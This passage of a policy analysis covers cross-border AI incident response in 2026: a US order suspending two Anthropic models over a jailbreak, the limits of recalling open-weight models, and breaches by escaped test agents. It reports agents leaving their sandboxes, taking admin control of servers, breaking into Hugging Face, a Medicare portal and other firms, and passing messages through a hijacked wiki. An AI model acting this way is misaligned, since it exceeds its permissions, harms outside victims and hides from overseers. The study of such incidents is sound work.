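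The investigation would probably start with the victims, whose logs show the internet address that the attack came from. The address may lead to a cloud firm, although a model could hide its location by passing traffic through other computers. Someone then needs the power to make the firm identify the customer who was using that address. The firm's answer is only as reliable as its identity checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud firms verify their foreign customers, but had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The export rule of November 2026 encourages checks at foreign data centres, but only where American chip controls apply.

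Even a careful check might identify only the person whose card details the model had stolen. The account could still show what other machines the model had rented. Investigators would also want to ask other cloud firms whether they had seen the same card or login details, which a power limited to one named company would not allow.

Next, someone has to order the cloud firm to disconnect the machines. Malaysia can give that order to any data centre on its territory. If the operator is American, the US government may be able to give the same order. Disconnection should come before any long investigation of what the machines are running, since even the cloud firm may not know. The law would have to let officials act on reasonable suspicion. They will sometimes disconnect an innocent company, so it seems fair to offer a quick appeal and some compensation.

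Turning off a rented machine can destroy evidence, because it normally erases the working memory and the cloud firm may soon give the disk space to another customer. A shutdown order should require the firm to cut the network connection first and copy what it can before turning anything off. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member ask another to get stored computer data preserved, and members must keep a contact point available at all hours. But China is not a member, and the convention is for criminal cases. When a model escapes by itself, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime.

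With those powers, Malaysia could deal with the copy on its territory. If the model had also rented computers in Brazil and South Africa, those governments would need similar powers, and all three would have to act at about the same time. Otherwise, a surviving copy could rent more machines. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively judged that existing institutions are less able to improvise in loss-of-control cases than in biological or cyber ones.

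### Many countries, few cloud firms

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 70% of the global market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. The World Bank reports an estimate that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. A fault at one of these companies can therefore affect many countries at once, even if no attack or runaway model is involved.

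On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services began to fail in North America. The outage spread to the Asia-Pacific region and affected 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also failed. Users filed more than 130,000 fault reports on the website Downdetector, according to IT-Online's *Microsoft outage exposes risks of concentrated digital workflows* (2026). The disruption lasted more than 12 hours by one account and about 24 by another.

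British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people with urgent problems to phone instead, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. Pharmacists in Britain warned of prescription delays. Japan's government said its information systems were affected, and the Philippine Supreme Court had trouble answering email. One estimate put insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

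CityNews traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, a surge of Teams traffic as the service switched to backup systems, and gateway capacity that was offline. The surge shows that rerouting can spread a failure as well as limit one. Local data centres would not necessarily have helped, because a defect in shared software can appear wherever a company runs it.

The affected governments could work around the failure but not repair it. Air India temporarily rerouted its email, and the police still had telephones. Everyone depended on Microsoft to explain the cause and estimate when service would return. While the cause was unconfirmed, people on social media speculated about a cyberattack, and Australia's cyber security minister could tell the public only that Microsoft did not suspect one.

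If a government ordered a widely used model shut down everywhere, hospitals in dozens of countries might lose it at once, including in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Before giving the order, officials would need to know who depends on the model and whether those users can manage without it.

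## Access to hosted models and to downloadable weights

In June 2026 the US government gave an order of almost that kind, and within hours users everywhere lost two of the world's most capable models. The order worked because both models were hosted. Every request went to computers that the developer, Anthropic, controlled or rented, so the company only had to stop answering. If it had published the weights, anyone who had already downloaded them could have kept using the models. Foreign governments therefore worry that another state may switch off a hosted model their hospitals use, and that no state can switch off an open-weight model that someone is using to attack them.

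### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous ones). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws.

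In a letter received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It had finished by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working.

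A provider usually knows how a customer pays and which internet address a request comes from. These give a rough idea of where the customer is but don't show citizenship. The export rules complicate this further because they don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign. A Brazilian engineer in Texas with a green card could have used Fable 5, but a Brazilian colleague on a temporary visa could not. Many companies also build models into their own software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic might see only that a company's sales program had sent a request, not which employee was using it.

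The letter did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two very different accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

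Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that these grounds did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

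Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, and its own small model, Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic was judging its own product and wanted it back on sale, but the government's case is also hard to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control agency BIS, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

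Nobody has shown that the jailbreak harmed anyone, and Anthropic never lost control of the model, so this was a hazard rather than an AI incident. The case shows how a worldwide shutdown works, but it is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a model already doing damage.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The letters are therefore fast enough for an emergency, but few people check the decision.

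Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited two provisions. One lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

The essay argues that neither provision is likely to cover people who only use a hosted model. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users receive answers, not the weights. The government could argue that the answers release the technology because rivals can train their own models on large numbers of them, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies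 of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal case at least plausible. He thinks the weights clearly count as technology, and that some dangerous answers might too, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

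These doubts matter for incident response because a provider that thinks an order is unlawful may challenge it in court while the model keeps running. Export law is also poorly suited to the danger the government described. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using what Sacks described as a potential weapon, while a British hospital would have lost access. A power to suspend a model for everyone would suit that danger better.

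### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", all American organisations, to use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. A second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

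By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Users see a notice when a request is blocked, and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Because Anthropic runs Fable 5 centrally, it could fix the flaw once for everyone. A hospital in São Paulo that used the model got the fix without having to do anything or know about the flaw.

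Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- It will let officials test important new models, and their safeguards, before release.
- It will promptly tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with them and other developers on a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

The company describes these as partly existing work and partly its own proposals, so they may not have been conditions for lifting the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. The second commitment is the most striking for other countries. Anthropic has promised to tell Washington if, for example, it discovers that criminals have jailbroken a model to attack Brazilian banks, but the announcement makes no similar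 promise to Brazil.

### Governments without a say

Anthropic had only just offered the EU access to Mythos 5, after weeks of negotiations, when the order took it away, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such precautions should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Commission then had to take the matter up with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) remarks that the EU had learned that the power to cut off access lay outside Brussels.

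Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. An unnamed source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain did not get an exemption. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify, according to Fortune (2026).

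The G7 leaders met in France a few days later. According to Silicon Canals, President Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked what would happen to an economy if a foreign government could switch off the models it depended on. Diplomats discussed giving "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Such a scheme would help the chosen partners, but Washington would presumably still choose them.

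The order also hindered people trying to prevent attacks. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some organisations in healthcare, power and water, so they could search their systems for weaknesses. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions, partly because the order slowed this work.

The effect on ordinary services is less clear. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had already built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been available for only three days. Few can have depended on it heavily, and they could switch to Opus 4.8. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year, or against all of Anthropic's models, would do far more damage.

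The French AI and Digital Council described the order as the "kill switch" becoming real, but it considers a large or lasting cut-off of office software or cloud hosting unlikely. Still, it notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Governments therefore had a precedent for losing American software in one country, but not everywhere at once.

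### Whether this was national control at work

One could reply that the case shows national control working well and does not support the idea that AI is one global system. The US government saw a danger in an American company's product and acted three days after its release, without needing a treaty or foreign permission. On this view, the other governments were really complaining about losing a useful import.

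The reply is right about containment. If Fable 5 had been helping attackers shut down Brazilian hospitals, Brazil would have benefited from a government that could stop the model in one evening. The attacks would have continued longer while the G7 negotiated a joint decision.

But only the United States had this control. It learned of the jailbreak from an American company, could order another American company to withdraw the model, and then worked with that company on the repair. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so Britain had some ability to detect problems. Britain could also have blocked the service at home, but it could not have stopped people elsewhere from using the model, repaired it, or kept it running for British hospitals. The access stage was separable for the United States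 but not for Britain. The US government had that power because people all over the world were using one American service.

The case also shows only that the US government can act on its own concerns. If Brazil reported that an American model was causing serious harm, US officials might think the harm minor or the evidence poor. Brazil could block the service within its borders, but that would not stop an attacker in another country from using it against Brazilian targets.

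Chatham House argues that shared risks require a minimum of global governance, including information exchange, technical measures such as kill switches, and emergency channels between governments. In June, even a simple duty to give notice could have let foreign officials see the evidence and warn hospitals to switch models, and it need not have delayed the order.

### Limits by country and ownership

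Providers also restrict access on their own initiative. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. A company with a Chinese parent is therefore ineligible even if it is based in Singapore.

Rules about ownership are easier to apply than rules about nationality because a provider can check a company's owners once, when it signs a contract. They are less effective against individuals, who can hide their location and pay with someone else's card. Such limits might help in a local emergency, for example if Brazil asked a provider to withdraw a faulty medical model from Brazilian hospitals, but they would do little against an attacker who could connect from elsewhere.

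### Some governments get access first

Since April 2026, American developers have released several of their most capable models in stages. Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos only to selected partners. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group first, reportedly because the US government asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had called on developers to let the government test new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days, but companies lobbied against it.

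This arrangement is officially voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework it was using, and it was unclear whether the framework let developers share models with foreign governments.

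Early access helps governments prepare, because a government that gets a model on the day of its public release has to start preparing at the same time as attackers. With early access, officials can find out what the model can do and what misuse looks like, and software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers learn to exploit them. In April, for example, AISI found that the first version of Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

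Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, apparently without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 later that month, when a newer version was already in use elsewhere.

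British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so one withheld model may not amount to a policy. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the first group small, since attackers might steal access from any tester. Still, AISI can test models before release only when companies let it. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that such an institute "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Britain could make testing a condition of sale there, but a developer could then release the model everywhere else first.

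### How far open-weight models lag behind

None of these access controls works once people have downloaded the weights. Chinese companies are among the most important suppliers of open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have also published weights.

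The delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability gives governments time to prepare. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated this delay at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites these figures and describes later releases as mixed evidence on whether the gap was closing. The estimate is now old, and *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers made significant progress towards the American leaders in the summer of 2026. If the old range still held and applied to hacking, an open-weight model could match the April version of Mythos at any time between September 2026 and early 2028. That range is too wide to plan around, so preparing for the early end would be safer.

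The dispute over Fable 5 provides more recent but limited evidence. Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit, but so could weaker models, which suggests that the task was easy. The cybersecurity leaders who opposed the order called Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over rivals such as Kimi. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Neither is neutral, because the cybersecurity leaders wanted the restrictions lifted and Anthropic sells access to Mythos.

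### What remains possible after release

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a large model, and a week later researchers find that the model can take over the control systems of water utilities. The company can delete the files and Hugging Face can remove its copy. This prevents some new downloads, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using them or pass them on.

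The company also can't repair copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 works only if the person running the model also runs the classifier. Users can fairly cheaply train the model further to stop refusing dangerous requests, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence banned military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

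Cloud firms may be able to do more, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored as one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 25 chips, or about 13 if compressed to half the size. Many attackers would have to rent those chips, and cloud firms could refuse to run the model for them, although the firms often can't see what their customers are running. Some also offer open-weight models as hosted services, as Amazon does with Z.ai's, and can withdraw them as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Cloud firms couldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own equipment.

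Responders also have to protect the likely targets. Someone needs to tell water utilities which equipment is vulnerable and what an attack looks like. The utilities can then install software fixes, disconnect control systems from the internet, or have staff operate the pumps by hand.

### Preparing at home

Most of this protective work happens in the country that might be attacked. Brazil does not need permission from China or the United States to disconnect its own pumps. Brazilian researchers with the chips and expertise can also download the weights and test the model, without waiting months for access as ENISA had to. A capable country can handle much of the detection and defence for open-weight models by itself. Neither that country nor the developer's own government can stop such a model elsewhere.

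The events of June gave other governments a reason to prefer open-weight models. A British hospital that runs one on its own computers can't lose access to it because of a letter from the US government. But the hospital would not receive central repairs like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5, and a small hospital may have nobody who can repair the model. Public bodies that adopt open-weight models to avoid depending on foreign providers will need a national team to help with repairs.

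They may also depend on a foreign government for the next version. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and immediately began requiring companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would restrict the weights of some of the most advanced models, including those with at least two trillion parameters trained on data that China considers important to its security. It would not restrict certain hosted services. The US order of June, by contrast, cut off a hosted service whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

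China's commerce ministry said that without the proposed export controls, terrorists or criminals might use AI technology against critical infrastructure. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry also promised automatic licences for some exports involving open-source AI and said technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The exemption is realistic, since no licence requirement could recall published weights. If the final rules are stricter than the ministry suggests, foreign users will keep the models they have but might not get newer ones.

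### The case for rules before release

Others conclude that because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after release, the decision to release it matters most, and one developer makes that decision for every country. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They propose common standards that would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

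A strict law in Europe would not protect European water utilities if a developer elsewhere could publish an equally dangerous model. Common rules would need to cover every developer capable of building one. For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them, though perhaps not for long if training becomes cheaper. The rules would also depend on testers finding the danger in time, and users often discover abilities that the developer missed.

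Even imperfect rules could delay the release of some dangerous models, but the delay would be useful only if countries used it to improve their defences. Özcan and colleagues recommend investing in public preparedness as well as safer releases, and each depends on the other. If an open-weight model can follow a closed one within five months, a country has about five months to find and fix its vulnerable water systems. Small utilities with old equipment could easily need longer, which is a good reason to want some control over when the weights are released.

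## What the cross-border incidents of 2026 showed

A country can defend its own systems only if it notices a danger or someone warns it. When developers' AI agents got into outside systems in 2026, some victims got no warning for months. The known breaches did little lasting damage, so they were a mild test of incident response, but they are still the best record so far of who noticed, who acted and who found out late.

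### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but intended to keep the agents off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, in search of answers to the test problems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give most of the following sequence:

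- Late May: An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July.
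- 11 July: Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to Dubach, who reconstructed the attack on his website.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.
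- 19 July: Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff, who began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies matched their evidence.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face contained the breach on its own systems but could not stop the agents, which kept running for another six days and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Only OpenAI could prevent them from trying another company, by shutting them down, and nobody there yet knew this was necessary. OpenAI itself took time to find everything it had to stop. It reported that the research model and related models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version running on 29 July.

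OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July alert did not know about it or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. By 5 July, OpenAI had lost control of its agents on at least one server, six days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. A rule that required reports only after harm to outsiders would have applied too late to prevent the breach.

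Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate the attack. The hosted models its staff tried first refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. This meant that an American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by an American model. A national response team could keep an open-weight model ready for victims that lack the hardware or staff to run one.

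The case is only weakly cross-border because both companies are headquartered in the United States. But the agents ran code on Hugging Face computers in four cloud regions and used accounts on other companies' services, so investigators had to trace the attack through several organisations. The two companies established between themselves that OpenAI's models were behind it. Hugging Face had asked the police to look for an attacker, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

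OpenAI's account has had some outside scrutiny. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026) mentions in a post of the same title that OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May warning and the response after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It expects full investigations to take weeks or months, with narrower early reports to establish basic facts.

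### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case crossed a border more clearly. In June, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The site did not hold patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. Unusually, the public can see how the government responded, because a senator's request led it to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the following events, all in Australian time:

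- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after searching through old test and training runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: Staff saw the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later.
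- 15 September: The agency confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
- 24 September: The government announced it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia about the breach, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. It dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, so OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, and knew but did not tell Australia for the next 30. The total mixes time zones, because the breach took place on 18 June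 in San Francisco but on 19 June in Canberra. In Australian dates throughout, the delay was 83 days, with 54 before the discovery and 29 after it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information early (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That seems right, because the email Australia eventually received was only a few paragraphs long, and OpenAI could have sent a shorter one in August to say that the portal had a weakness and that it was still investigating.

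Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese asked investigators to examine why government systems had missed it. The agency that held the logs noticed nothing, and the company that held the agent's records took almost eight weeks to find the relevant ones. OpenAI began its search only because of the Hugging Face breach, so the Medicare case might otherwise still be unknown.

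The government's own delays were shorter. Services Australia rated the impact as low and treated the matter as a software weakness to fix. When an aide to the responsible minister asked on 19 September whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that nobody had. Officials were also worried about publicity, and the security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without the government's agreement. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, but its call with the security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September. That six-day wait would have been dangerous if the agent had still been active.

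Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks by then. It is unclear whether Altman knew. If he did not, this higher-level contact was useless because the company had not passed the information up to him.

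On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting by AI companies within set deadlines. It concluded that OpenAI had not broken any current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that, for now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that the government plans legislation in 2027.

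### Tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google had similar failures, but much less is public about their responses. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The package went to a public library of downloadable code, so responders might have had to warn people far beyond the three organisations.

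Google's case became public on 18 September. In a test in May, its Gemini model accessed three companies' systems, according to AI Central's newsletter *The Tireless Threat*. The testers had invented a target, but its web address belonged to a real company, and the test environment again had internet access it should not have had.

Anthropic announced its earliest breach 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on the date in April. Google announced its own after 110 to 140 days. These figures are not directly comparable with the 84 days in Australia, since either company may have told the victims privately much earlier. If all six victim organisations were American, these were domestic incidents and provide little evidence about warnings between countries.

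AI Central describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from users to public hosting sites. OpenAI could not notify those users because it could no longer connect the images to the accounts that had uploaded them. A legal duty to notify them would have achieved nothing unless OpenAI had also kept records linking images to accounts, which would have reduced users' privacy.

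### What outsiders and victims found

Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to each other, leaving roughly 18,000 posts that outside researchers found. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says the company called for more openness about such events. Its leaders had by then known about the incident for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

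OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported promptly. It's also uncertain which EU reporting duty applied, if any, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

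After the wiki story, OpenAI promised a disclosure policy within weeks (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). By 18 September it had disclosed six more incidents and promised to publish cases within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, it would have run out on 28 August, 13 days before the email. But OpenAI can change the policy, and it decides when a case is ready.

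In other incidents the victim had no large developer to ask for an explanation. On 25 October an AI agent first got into an internal sales system at WorkOS, an American company that sells tools to software developers. WorkOS noticed unusual activity in the system on 30 October and closed public access to it. The company announced the breach on 2 November, and by 6 November an independent researcher had come forward to say that the agent had escaped from a test (Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026)). Like Hugging Face, WorkOS contained the breach before it knew who was behind it.

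Spain's data-protection authority has received what it calls its first notification of a breach by an autonomous agent. The affected organisation reported that the agent had altered personal data and accessed invoices. The authority cautioned that this account needed further analysis, and that identifying the model would not show that its provider's systems had been compromised. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an agent trying to obtain cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies.

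### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, from ordinary photographs. Victims and journalists could see the images as they appeared, so governments did not need xAI to tell them about the problem.

Authorities in different jurisdictions acted separately. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. The European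 Commission began an investigation later in January, and Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February.

None of this required a treaty or common rulebook. Each government could use its own law or networks, and together they probably put more pressure on the company than any one of them could have alone. But Indonesia's block could not protect Indonesian women from users abroad unless the company also changed the product in those users' countries.

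Separate action worked fairly well here because the harm was visible and X wanted to keep its users in all these countries. The Australian government could not see the Medicare agent, which had no Australian users for a regulator to cut off.

### Who detected and contained the incidents

The table counts days from the first known access to the victim's systems, except where it gives the time to a public announcement.

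| Case | Developer's country | Location of computers | Victim's country | Who detected it | Who stopped it | Days until the victim or its government heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | US | Hugging Face's were in four cloud regions | US | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI at the source | 9 |
| Medicare portal | US | Unknown | Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | Nobody during the breach; Services Australia later closed the portal | 84, or 83 in Australian dates |
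| Anthropic's tests | US | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 91–120 to announcement |
| Gemini test | US | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 110–140 to announcement |
| German wiki | US | Unknown | Germany | Outside researchers | Unknown | Unknown |
| WorkOS | Unknown; an independent researcher ran the agent | Unknown | US | WorkOS | WorkOS | At most 12 |
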